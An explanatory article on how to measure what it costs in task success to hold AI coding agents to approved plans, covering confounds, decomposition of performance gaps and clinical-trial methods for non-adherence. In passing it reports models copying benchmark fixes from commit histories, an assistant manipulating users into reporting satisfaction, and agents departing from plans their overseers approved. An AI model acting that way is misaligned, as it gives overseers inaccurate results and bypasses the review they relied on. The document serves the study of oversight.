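# Confounds in measuring the performance cost of plan adherence

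## What it costs to hold an AI system to a plan

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, to work through a task over many steps. The people in charge of an agent can hold it to a plan that someone has approved, or let it find its own way to the goal. The difference in success between these two arrangements is often called the cost of adherence, but it usually includes more than the effect of following a plan. The agent held to a plan may also do worse because the plan was bad, because a weaker model had to carry out a plan that a stronger one wrote, or because the free agent had more attempts.

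### Fixing a bug in four phases

Software repair is a good example because the plan is short and many coding agents already come with it. When someone reports a bug in an open-source program, the agent should find the faulty code, write a failing test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch by running tests. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) identifies much the same sequence in the built-in instructions of several coding agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Suppose an engineer has read and approved the four phases.

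A *plan* here is a list of steps or phases set before the work starts, and the *planner* is whoever writes it. In this case the planner is the coding agent's developers, but it could also be the user, a second model, or the same model in an earlier call. The *executor* is the model that then works on the task, and *adherence* is the degree to which its actions follow the plan's steps in order.

Most executors work in a *ReAct loop*, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a line or two of reasoning, takes one action, reads the result, and repeats. With the bug, it might reason that an error message points to a certain file, open that file, read it, and reason again. The loop copes well with surprises. Yao and colleagues compare it to a cook who has no salt and uses soy sauce and pepper instead. But it can also let the model drift from its plan, because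 each action depends mostly on what the model has just read. Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as a run grows longer and error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning accumulate after it.

Three runs of SWE-agent, which they picked as illustrations, give an idea of the range:

- One opened the faulty file, wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug, edited the file, tested the edit more thoroughly, edited again for corner cases, ran the test once more and submitted a working patch.
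- One spent its first four steps on a reproduction test before it had looked at the code, then navigated, patched and validated. The patch did not fix the bug.
- One read code for three steps, made an edit at the fourth and submitted it with no test of any kind. That patch failed too.

Hand-picked runs cannot show whether the departures caused the failures, and in some cases from the same study, a model reached the correct patch only when it had no plan and skipped reproduction. The runs do illustrate how adherence can be scored. Liu and colleagues measure the share of planned phases that occur at all, which is 0.5 for the run that only read and edited, and the share that first occur in the right relative order, which is 0.75 for the run that began with tests. They deduct for phases that are not in the plan but not for returning to a phase, so the successful run, which patched twice, counts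 as fully adherent.

In all three runs the plan was *advisory*, meaning the executor had it in its instructions but could depart from it. An *enforced* plan is one the surrounding software makes the executor follow. For the bug, the software could give the executor one phase at a time and withhold the editing tool until a new test failed on the old code.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements and a third with no plan, keeping the model and its available actions the same. Without a plan, the model ran in an ordinary ReAct loop. For the advisory version, the researchers added a plan the model had written to the context of that loop. For the enforced version, the model first declared what kind of plan the task needed, and software then passed the task to a program built to execute that kind of plan.

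Those programs differed in *strictness*, meaning how much a set-up limits departure from the plan or revision of it, from allowing none to allowing complete freedom. One program carried out a complete plan with no replanning, while another let the model revise the remaining steps after each result.

### Why overseers want adherence

An overseer can read a plan before the AI system carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the software blocks edits until the user approves a plan, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar read-only mode for Google's coding agent.

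Anthropic's lesson for engineering teams, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, builds a review process on this. The engineer asks what the change could break and which step is riskiest, and keeps revising the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. The sample plan lists the three files that will change, the order of the work, and the tests that will show the change works. It also identifies one risk, which is that a service accepts only 50 requests a second, so the new page must store results. Anyone who objects at this point only has to edit the plan. The engineer then commits the approved plan to the code repository, and a later review compares the finished change with it.

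In this process, the software enforces only the approval. Once the engineer accepts the plan, the agent can edit files, and the lesson's rule for work that departs from the plan is to update the plan in the same commit. In the vocabulary above, the approved plan is still advisory. Reviewing a plan in advance is useful only if the agent's actions resemble it. If an engineer approves four phases and receives a patch from a run with only two, some of the work they reviewed was never done.

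The result may not reveal this either. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped a coding benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories instead of working them out.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind gave an older, cleaner demonstration in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained one model on grade-school arithmetic problems using feedback on final answers only, and another to imitate human solutions step by step. The two models had similar error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when human raters checked correctly answered problems, they found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's solutions, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. One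 of those solutions stated that there are "2 days in a day" but still reached the correct number of face masks.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters disagreed considerably and the ranges around the two error rates overlap. Uesato and colleagues expected arithmetic to be a mild case, though, because a wrong step in a sum usually spoils the answer. In other work a bad step can improve the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

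### Why the price matters

A few months earlier, *The spectrum* (2022), from the non-profit research lab Ought, had made the case for judging steps and not only results. It contrasted systems that people trust because each part does an understandable job with systems that people trust because the results have been good. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of the first kind. It had never been launched before, but engineers expected it to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood.

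The same essay is pessimistic about incentives. If developers divide a task into sensible parts and then train the whole system to improve a single measure of overall performance, that measure almost always rises, but the parts gradually stop meaning what their designers intended. Ought expected strong pressure to train systems this way, and less pressure the better step-by-step systems perform.

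In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) express the same worry in terms of an *alignment tax*, the performance that a developer gives up by using a safer method. Any such tax may hinder adoption, because developers are under pressure to deploy the most capable model. If holding a system to an approved plan appears to lower its success rate by fifteen points, many developers will stop doing it. An estimate that is too high therefore does harm, and one that is too low leads overseers to give up more performance than they expected.

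Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a negative tax, meaning a gain in performance. They trained reward models, which score candidate solutions, to pick the best of many attempts at a mathematics problem. Models trained on step-by-step labels picked correct solutions more often than those trained on final answers. This result concerns scoring written reasoning and provides little evidence about agents that must follow a plan while they act, but the method behind it is more relevant.

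They reported two confounds in their large-scale comparison. The two kinds of reward model were trained on different datasets, and final-answer grading had rewarded some solutions with faulty reasoning. So they trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the supervision. The advantage held, but they could not say for certain which form of outcome supervision was the appropriate baseline, and they invited readers to decide for themselves.

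### The raw gap and the adherence cost

The same trouble arises with plans. Take an invented case in which a coding agent left to itself fixes 60 bugs out of 100 and a plan-bound system fixes 45. The *raw gap* is 15 points:

raw gap = success rate of the free-acting baseline − success rate of the plan-bound system

The *free-acting baseline* is the comparison run in which the executor does not have to follow the plan. The definition sets no other condition, so the two systems may use different models or have different amounts of time, and the difference in their performance still counts as a raw gap.

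The *adherence cost* is narrower. It is the success lost when the same executor, with the same plan, tasks and budget, goes from an advisory to an enforced plan:

adherence cost = success rate with the plan advisory − success rate with the plan enforced

*Budget* means the steps, tokens and attempts that a run may use. If the executor in the invented case fixes 48 bugs when it may depart from the plan and 45 when it must follow it, the adherence cost is 3 points, a fifth of the raw gap. The cost can also be negative, meaning that adherence improves performance. Oota and colleagues report higher success under enforcement in several of their comparisons, though not always on equal budgets.

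Five confounds account for most of the confusion between the two quantities. *Plan quality* is how likely a plan is to succeed if a competent executor carries it out. A plan that omits validation will leave some bugs unfixed, however closely the executor follows it. A *capability gap between planner and executor* can also hurt performance, since a strong planner may write steps that a weak executor cannot perform, and a weak planner may hold a strong executor to a poor approach. *Task selection* matters because a bug with an obvious one-line fix hardly needs four phases, so a test set full of such bugs will make any plan look like overhead. *Strictness* matters because software that forbids a second patch after a failed validation will reduce performance more than software that lets the executor go back, even with the same plan. The *choice of baseline* can create a gap by itself, for instance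 if the free agent is scored by pass@5, which counts a bug as fixed when any one of five attempts succeeds, while the plan-bound agent gets a single attempt.

A sixth confound is the *executor's training history*. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the instructions, the models still followed much of it, each in a version it had apparently learned in training. Deleting the written plan therefore doesn't give a plan-free baseline. An executor that already works in roughly the planned way loses little performance by following the plan, while one with different habits may lose a lot.

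### The benchmarks

Most measurements of these quantities come from eight public collections of tasks.

- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which the executor must resolve without seeing the tests that will judge its patch.
- **SWE-bench Pro** is a harder successor from the company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.
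- **ALFWorld** is a text-based game about household chores, in which the executor looks for objects and moves, cleans or heats them by typing commands.
- **WebArena** has the executor complete errands on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.
- **Mind2Web** draws on tasks that people carried out on real websites, and researchers score it by single steps as well as by whole tasks.
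- **OSWorld** gives the executor a real desktop operating system and ordinary office, browser and system tasks to do on it.
- **τ²-bench** simulates customer service, with company rules that the agent must respect and a simulated customer who can also take actions.
- **Crafter** is a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and works through a list of achievements.

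Scores on the two coding benchmarks need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting Verified scores. Engineers audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve reliably and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

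OpenAI recommended Pro in its place but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. By then, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

These two defects have opposite effects on the measured performance loss from following a plan. A test that rejects correct patches fails both the free agent and the plan-bound agent, which shrinks any gap between their scores. Memorised fixes probably widen the gap. A model that remembers the official patch doesn't need to reproduce the bug, so a plan that requires this step can only slow it down or lead it into mistakes. The free agent's score therefore rises, and the plan appears to reduce performance more than it would on a bug the model had never seen.

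## Splitting the cost into its parts

An agent's success rate depends on the model that acts, its plan, how strictly the software holds it to that plan, its budget, and its tasks. Writing the success rate as a function of these five variables lets us define each confound exactly.

### A function for success

Write the expected success rate as

Success(E, P, s, B, T)

where E is the executor, P the plan, s the strictness, B the budget and T the set of tasks. P can be "none", in which case strictness has no meaning. The adherence cost is the loss when s alone changes, from advisory to enforced. The confounds change other arguments:

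- A capability difference is a change in E, for example from a strong model to a cheap one. Training history belongs here too, because fine-tuning a model to follow plans produces a different executor.
- The effect of having a plan is a change in P from none to some advisory plan.
- A difference in plan quality is a change in P from one plan to another at the same strictness.
- An unequal budget is a change in B.
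- Task selection is a change in T. It usually applies to both systems at once, so it creates no gap of its own, but it can enlarge or shrink all the other differences.

The choice of baseline sets the values in the first term of the raw gap, so it isn't a separate argument of the function. The function also omits the planner, because the planner affects success through the plan it writes and the budget it uses. A mismatch between planner and executor therefore appears in the interaction between E and P. For example, a plan that relies on a debugger may suit an executor that can use one but be useless to an executor that can't.

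Success is an expected value because an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and stored instructions, shows what can go wrong with only a few runs per task. Suppose two set-ups each have a 50% chance of solving any task on any run. If a researcher runs each set-up three times per task, the first will do worse than the second on about 34% of tasks by chance, and adding more tasks won't reduce that share. A search for "the tasks that enforcement harms" would therefore find many even if enforcement made no difference.

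Budget is hard to hold fixed, because writing a plan and checking actions against it both use tokens. As Zhang explains, this overhead is part of the effect if the question is whether to deploy a system as it stands. If the question is which system to choose for a given token budget, the researcher has to set a cap in advance and decide how each system may use it. Matching runs by the number of tokens they used doesn't work, because the set-up affects that number. Zhang cites a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the gains from augmenting an agent often vanished once the plain agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed description of each page.

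Changing only P is not quite possible either, because two plans with different steps will also differ in length and phrasing. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments that change one fact in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, where the wording has to change along with the fact. To measure this effect, a researcher can reword one plan without altering its steps and see how much the success rate changes. The difference in success rate between two plans should be larger than that change before the researcher attributes it to plan quality.

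### A 25-point gap, one change at a time

In an invented example with three models, a strong model that normally serves as a planner solves 70% of tasks alone. A cheaper executor solves 60% acting freely, 62% when it writes its own plan and treats it as advice, and 57% when software enforces that plan. It solves 45% when the software enforces a plan written by a weak planner. The budget and tasks are the same throughout.

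Someone who compared only the strong model and the last system would find a raw gap of 25 points and might report it as the price of holding an AI system to a plan. Changing one argument at a time breaks it up:

| Change | Before | After | Points lost | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model to executor, both without a plan | 70 | 60 | 10 | Capability |
| No plan to own plan as advice | 60 | 62 | −2 | Having a plan |
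| Own plan as advice to own plan enforced | 62 | 57 | 5 | Enforcement |
| Own plan to weak planner's plan, both enforced | 57 | 45 | 12 | Plan quality |
| Total | 70 | 45 | 25 | |

Adherence accounts for only 5 points of the 25-point gap. Most of the gap comes from the weaker executor and the weaker plan, though having a plan helps the executor a little.

The parts always add up to the total, because the success rate after one change is the rate before the next. Banks use the same procedure, which they call a walk, to explain why two forecasts of loan losses differ when the loan data, the economic scenario and the models have all changed. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, show that a walk accounts for the whole difference whatever order the analyst makes the changes in, but that the size of each part generally depends on that order.

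### How the order changes the split

Suppose the team also runs the executor with the weak planner's plan as advice, and it solves 58%. The four runs with a plan then look like this:

| | Advisory | Enforced | Adherence cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own plan | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| Weak planner's plan | 58 | 45 | 13 |
| Loss from the weaker plan | 4 | 12 | |

Going from the executor's own advisory plan to the weak planner's enforced plan loses 17 points. The team can correctly split this loss in two ways. If it enforces first and then swaps the plan, it will attribute 5 points to enforcement and 12 to plan quality. If it swaps the plan first, it will attribute 13 points to enforcement and 4 to plan quality.

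They differ by 8 points because the plan and its enforcement interact. An executor that may depart from a bad plan can skip the steps that don't work, and enforcement prevents this. Those 8 points arise only when a bad plan is enforced, so they can be attributed to either the plan or the enforcement.

This executor's adherence cost therefore depends on the plan. It is 5 points with the executor's own plan and 13 with the weak planner's, and it might be negative with an expert's plan that corrected the executor's bad habits. A report of an adherence cost should name the plan, the executor, the budget and the tasks, since the cost depends on all of them.

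The 10 points for capability also depend on the order of the changes, since they come from comparing the two models without any plan. If the strong model solved only 48% when held to the weak planner's plan, then a team that imposed the plan first and swapped the models last would put the capability difference at 3 points, because a strong model can't make much use of its ability if the software won't let it leave a bad plan.

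### Averaging over the orders

Averaging over all the orders avoids having to pick one. Each change's average is called its Shapley value, a term from cooperative game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff among players. Two changes have two possible orders, so enforcement gets 9 points, the average of 5 and 13, and plan quality gets 8, the average of 12 and 4. These add up to 17.

Enforcing one plan lowers the score by 5 points and enforcing the other lowers it by 13, so the 9-point average matches neither plan. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) raises a similar objection in economics, where researchers divide the difference between two groups' average outcomes into parts, and the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. Averaging the two answers removes that choice, but it also hides distinctions a researcher may want to make. In the invented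 case, the averages would be the same if enforcing either plan lowered the score by exactly 9 points, but a team could then no longer reduce the loss by switching plans.

The method also needs many runs. Five inputs give 32 combinations, so a team that has measured only the two endpoints has 30 left. Mei and Lin add that every combination has to make sense to run, and "no plan, enforced" doesn't. They recommend merging inputs that depend on each other, but merging the plan with the strictness would lose the distinction between plan quality and enforcement. It is easier to leave the no-plan run out of the averaging and start from an advisory plan.

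Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. (This is not the Liu of *From Plan to Action*.) The planning component was an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, with no approved plan and no enforcement. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, planning lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.7 points, averaged over all orders of adding the components. But adding it to an agent that already had the other four lowered accuracy from 42% to 24%. The 42% and 24% figures each come from only 100 questions, though an 18-point drop is still far from the 5.7-point average.

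Other results in the same study suggest that interactions matter less. On a question-answering benchmark, a formula that gave each component a fixed effect, regardless of which other components were present, explained 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. This is partly because tool use had by far the largest effect. With the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent with tools alone did about as well as one with all five components.

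Averages of this kind are more useful for ranking. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses them to compare models in the planning, reasoning and acting roles of an agent. On algebra problems, the models' planning averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the scores another model gave their planning. These averages could help a team choose a planner, but they wouldn't measure the cost of enforcing any particular plan.

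### When only some runs follow the plan

An advisory plan raises a further difficulty because some runs will follow it and others won't. Clinical trials have the same problem when patients don't take their assigned drug.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a run gets a plan in its instructions. The executor solves 60% of tasks without the plan and 55% with it, and it adheres to the plan in half of the runs that include one. The baseline is no plan, so the 5-point loss combines the effect of having a plan with the effect of following it.

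Comparing the two groups as the coin assigned them gives a loss of 5 points. Medical statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials* (2026) describes it as measuring the effect of assigning a treatment, whether or not people adhere. The comparison is fair because it keeps the balance that the coin toss created, and it is the right one for a team deciding whether to add the plan to its prompt. It doesn't isolate the effect of following the plan, since half of the runs in the average didn't follow it.

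A per-protocol analysis, which looks only at the runs that adhered, can make a harmful plan look helpful. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the executor follows the plan on the easy ones and abandons it on the hard ones. The plan lowers success on easy tasks from 80% to 70% and leaves it at 40% on hard tasks. The overall rates are the same as before, 60% without the plan and 55% with it. But the adhering runs succeed 70% of the time, so the plan appears to add 10 points when it actually lowers success by 5.

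Grouping runs by what they did, regardless of assignment, is even worse. The runs that followed the plan succeed 70% of the time and all the others 53%, an apparent gain of 17 points. *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* warns of selection bias in both methods. In some drug trials, even patients who took a placebo faithfully had better outcomes than those who took it less faithfully. *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* explains that adherence comes after assignment, so selecting on it can bias an otherwise fair comparison.

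Pairing each adhering run with a no-plan run on the same task does not fix this. Zhang gives a counterexample about agents that look up stored skills, and it also applies to plans. In the plan version, every task is equally hard, every run has a 50% chance of success, and the plan has no effect. A run adheres to the plan exactly when it is going to succeed, perhaps because the executor only abandons the plan once something has gone wrong. All the adhering runs then succeed, compared with half of the independent no-plan runs on the same tasks, so the pairing wrongly attributes a 50-point gain to the plan.

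### The complier average effect

There is a way to estimate the effect on adhering runs without selecting them. The loss between the assigned groups is a weighted average:

5 = 0.5 × (loss among adhering runs) + 0.5 × (loss among the other runs)

If the plan has no effect on the other runs, the second term is zero and the loss among adhering runs must be 10 points. This matches the true loss in the example with easy and hard tasks, where the plan lowered success from 80% to 70%. The calculation takes the difference in success rate between the assigned groups and divides it by the share of runs that adhered.

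*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out when this ratio has a causal meaning. The ratio estimates the *complier average effect*, the average effect on people who take a treatment if and only if they are assigned to it. Assignment must be random, it must raise adherence, and nobody may do the opposite of what they were assigned. Assignment must also affect the outcome only by changing whether people take the treatment, which is called the *exclusion restriction*. If these conditions fail, the ratio still compares two differences between the assigned groups, but it does not have this causal meaning.

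For coding agents, the denominator has to account for adherence without a written plan, because the models that Liu and colleagues tested followed much of the plan even when they weren't given it. If 20% of the no-plan runs carry out the phases in order, the plan raises adherence by only 30 percentage points, from 20% to 50%. The ratio is then 5 divided by 0.3, or about 17 points instead of 10.

### Why a plan can affect runs that don't follow it

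The exclusion restriction often fails in medicine when the treatment involves information. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* discusses a trial of colorectal cancer screening in which 65% of the people invited in one age group attended. The invitation letter could have made people more aware of their cancer risk and led them to change their habits, even if they were never screened. The restriction is safer in a double-blind drug trial with a placebo, where patients don't know which pill they are taking. A model can't be blinded to a plan in the same way, because it has to read the plan to follow it.

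A plan in a model's context remains part of the input for every later action, including actions that depart from it. *The Regression Tax* (2026) provides some evidence that such text can affect performance even when the agent doesn't use it. The study tested skills, which are stored instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. Their names and descriptions stay in the system prompt whether or not the agent opens them. Across the study's comparisons, adding skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, and some of the new failures occurred in runs where the agent never opened a skill. Zhang considers this useful evidence but notes that the study didn't test the descriptions alone and ran each condition only once per task. Chance could therefore account for some of the changes.

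A plan can affect a run that doesn't fully follow it. Liu and colleagues found that a poorly followed plan can still help, but an abandoned plan can also do harm. A run might spend ten steps on a reproduction test, give up on it, and have ten fewer steps left for the patch. It would count as non-adherent even though trying to follow the plan had used up those steps.

The estimate for adhering runs is sensitive to the plan's effect on the other runs. If the plan lowers performance in the other runs by 2 points, the loss among adhering runs is 8 points. If it lowers performance in the other runs by 5 points, the loss is 5, and if it raises it by 3, the loss is 13.

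Spieker, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding the local average treatment effect in an instrumental variable analysis*, addressed this problem in a trial of text messages for people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers measured engagement by replies to messages that asked for one, but a message about taking medication can work on someone who reads it and never answers. So they replaced the exclusion restriction with a weaker assumption, that the messages' effect on people who don't engage is in the same direction as their effect on people who do, and no larger. If the overall loss is 5 points and half the runs adhere, this assumption puts the loss among adhering runs between 5 and 10 points.

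Their assumption is reasonable for health advice, but it may not hold for plans. A plan could help the runs that use only its useful parts and hurt the runs that follow it exactly. The loss among adhering runs would then be more than 10 points, which is outside the range.

Adherence is also a matter of degree. If a researcher counts a run as adherent only when it completes all four phases, a run that completes three is treated as if the plan had no effect on it. Spieker and colleagues note that such a yes-or-no cut-off tends to exaggerate the effect among adherers. They prefer to model the effect as proportional to engagement, and a researcher could do the same with the share of planned phases a run completes.

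A more basic problem is that "complier" describes a patient, and an agent run has no obvious counterpart. The medical analysis assumes it is fixed for each patient whether they would take the drug if assigned to it. An executor, however, may follow a plan on one run and ignore it on the next, even with the same task and plan. Zhang therefore calls the analogy only partial. To say which no-plan runs "would have adhered", a researcher has to choose how to match them to runs with a plan, for instance by giving them the same random seed, and the answer can depend on that choice.

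Comparing an advisory plan with an enforced one avoids part of the difficulty, because any effect of simply having the plan in the context is present in both groups. In the 25-point example, enforcing the executor's own plan lowered success from 62% to 57%. If half of the advisory runs already followed the plan, enforcement lowered the success rate of the other half by an average of 10 points. This estimate also assumes that enforcement has no effect on runs that would have followed the plan anyway. That is easier to believe than the exclusion restriction for a plan in the prompt, but it can still fail, since refused actions and extra checks use up steps and add text to the context.

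## Evidence from comparing runs that followed the plan with runs that did not

Comparing an advisory plan with an enforced one requires new runs, while analyzing existing logs takes less work. A team whose agent already has an advisory plan can score how closely each past run followed it, then check whether the runs that followed it closely succeeded more often. Liu and colleagues did this with four models and found a different result for almost every model.

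### Scoring a run

The study covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model. Each model ran under eight plan settings: the standard four-phase plan, no plan, and six variations that dropped, added, moved or repeated phases. The tasks were 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro. The total works out to ten runs per model on each task, which is consistent with one run per setting plus two repeats of the standard plan.

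Software sorted every action into a phase by fixed rules. Opening or searching files is navigation (N), and editing application code is patching (P). Writing or running a new test is reproduction (R) if the agent hasn't yet edited the application code, and validation (V) if it has. Running the project's existing tests is not in the standard plan, so it counts as an extra phase.

Each run then gets three scores:

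coverage = number of planned phases that occur ÷ number of planned phases

order = largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order ÷ number of planned phases

fidelity = number of planned phases ÷ number of different phases that are in the plan, the run or both

The overall score is their geometric mean:

adherence = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In the failed run from the introduction, the agent wrote tests before it had looked at the code. Reproduction first occurs at step 1, navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. All four phases occur, so coverage is 1. The plan puts navigation first, then reproduction, patching and validation, so the step numbers in planned order are 5, 1, 8, 10. The longest increasing series is 1, 8, 10, which makes the order score 3/4. If the run contained nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and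 adherence is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

The run that only read and edited code has a coverage of 2/4 and an order score of 2/4, which gives an adherence of 0.63. Each skipped phase counts twice because it lowers both scores. Useful extra work also lowers adherence. A run that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5 and an adherence of 0.93, even though Liu and colleagues consider running those tests good practice.

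### Solved runs adhered more, for two of the four models

For each model, Liu and colleagues tested whether solved runs tended to rank higher on adherence than unsolved ones. Under the standard plan, solved runs ranked significantly higher for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). DeepSeek-V3's solved runs were slightly more adherent than its unsolved runs, but the difference was well within chance. GPT-5 mini's solved runs were less adherent, though not significantly.

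A p-value gives no idea of the size of a difference. The scores from a closely related setting, in which the software repeated the same plan every five steps, are more informative:

| Model | p-value, standard plan | Solved runs' adherence, repeated plan | Unsolved runs' adherence, repeated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.00001 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.032 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
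| GPT-5 mini | 0.285 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 has a large gap here. Its p-value under the standard plan is weaker evidence than it appears because the comparison tests four models, and a common correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5 mini's reversed sign to bug difficulty. On easier bugs, where the bug report often contains everything needed to find the fault, the model tended to skip reproduction and go straight to the patch. On harder ones, it followed the plan more closely and failed more often.

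### Difficulty affects both adherence and success

A helpful plan can look harmful if the model follows it more often on hard tasks. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones, and follows the plan on 20 of the easy bugs and 80 of the hard ones. Without the plan, it solves 80% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones, and following the plan adds 5 percentage points to each rate. The runs that followed the plan then solve 45 of 100 bugs and the other runs solve 70 of 100, a 25-point gap even though the plan helps on both kinds of bug.

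Difficulty is hard to measure, which complicates the obvious remedy of comparing runs on equally hard tasks. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Fifty-five of the tasks went unsolved by every agent. Twelve of those needed only a small patch to a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. A researcher who relied on the annotators' ratings would therefore classify as easy some tasks that no agent solved.

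Since nearly every agent attempted every task, Mehtiyev and Assunção could compare runs on the same task instead of relying on ratings. When they compared runs by the same agent across tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones, as earlier studies had reported. But failed runs were shorter when they compared different agents on the same task, so the extra length in the first comparison had mostly reflected harder tasks.

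Agents whose behaviour resembled the four-phase plan, gathering more context before editing and putting more effort into validation, succeeded more consistently. But this comparison holds the task fixed while the agent varies, and better models may simply have better habits. On one bug in the web framework Django, Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the fault, made a single edit and checked it several times. GPT-4, also in Django, edited the code many times, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. The run that looks adherent succeeded, but it also came from a much stronger model. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the underlying model is the main influence on both behaviour and success, so it confounds the relationship between them.

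### Some failures cause low adherence

Failure can also cause low plan adherence, rather than result from it. Under a plan without reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 tasks, and the repeated errors eventually ended the runs. The same fault appeared on 413 tasks under a plan that added a closing summary. A run that ends this way may stop before the agent has patched or validated anything. With the summary plan, DeepSeek-R1's unsolved runs had an average coverage of 0.30, or one and a half phases out of five, compared with 0.57 for its solved runs.

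These runs failed because the format errors stopped the work, not because the model chose to leave the plan. The errors also caused the low adherence scores. If the same errors ended some runs under the standard plan, they account for part of DeepSeek-R1's correlation there too.

Less dramatic failures have a similar effect, because an agent can only validate a patch after writing one. On SWE-bench Pro, where average adherence was 13% lower than on Verified, Liu and colleagues found that the DeepSeek models often moved back and forth between navigation and patching without reaching validation. A low adherence score in such a run is partly due to the bug being too hard. Adherence, like success, is an outcome of the run, and early problems can lower both.

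### Patients who took their placebo

The same problem arose in the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of several drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. In 1980 its investigators compared the men by how many of their pills they had taken. Among those assigned to clofibrate, a drug that alters blood fats, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their pills died within five years, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer.

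The lower death rate among patients who took clofibrate faithfully doesn't show that the drug saved lives. In the placebo group, 15.1% of the 1,813 patients who took their pills faithfully died, compared with 28.2% of the 882 others, and a placebo can't have prevented those deaths. Of all patients assigned to each group, 20.0% died on clofibrate and 20.9% on placebo, so there was no evidence that the drug worked.

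The placebo pattern also appeared in a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, with an even larger gap. In that trial's placebo group, 5.1% of good adherers and 22.0% of poor adherers died, according to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*. The commentary offers several explanations, including that faithful patients may live more healthily in general and that a new complication may lead a man to stop taking his pills and also kill him. The complication is the closer parallel to an agent that abandons its plan after a string of errors.

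The 1980 investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, and the gap narrowed only from 13.1 points to 9.4. Many researchers concluded that no adjustment could rescue a comparison by adherence. *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2016) challenged this conclusion by reanalysing the placebo data. It pointed out that the original analysis had counted a missed clinic visit as zero adherence. Men who had missed their previous visit died at 1.8 times the rate of those who had attended it, so the scoring rule labelled dying men as non-adherent, a problem similar to that of DeepSeek-R1's crashed runs.

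Murray and Hernán instead carried forward each man's last known adherence and dropped men who missed several visits in a row. They also adjusted for events during the trial, such as angina, heart failure and new prescriptions, by giving more weight to men whose adherence was unusual for someone with their symptoms. The gap fell to 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). Their later *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018) used better survival models and produced estimates from −0.7 to 4.5 points, but the confidence intervals were more than 15 points wide.

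Agent logs suit this method better than clinic records in one way. An executor's choice at each step depends on the text in its context and on random sampling, and a complete log contains all of that text, whereas a clinic record can omit symptoms that the patient never reported. But no two runs have the same context for long, so a researcher has to summarise it, perhaps by the number of failed tests and the steps remaining. Such a summary can miss something important, such as that the model has memorised the fix for a bug it encounters.

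A placebo test for plans would also be useful. In one of Liu and colleagues' settings, the closing summary comes after the patch, so writing it should not affect whether the patch works. If runs with a summary solved more bugs than runs without one, the gap would measure how much adherent runs differ from others for reasons unrelated to the plan's effect.

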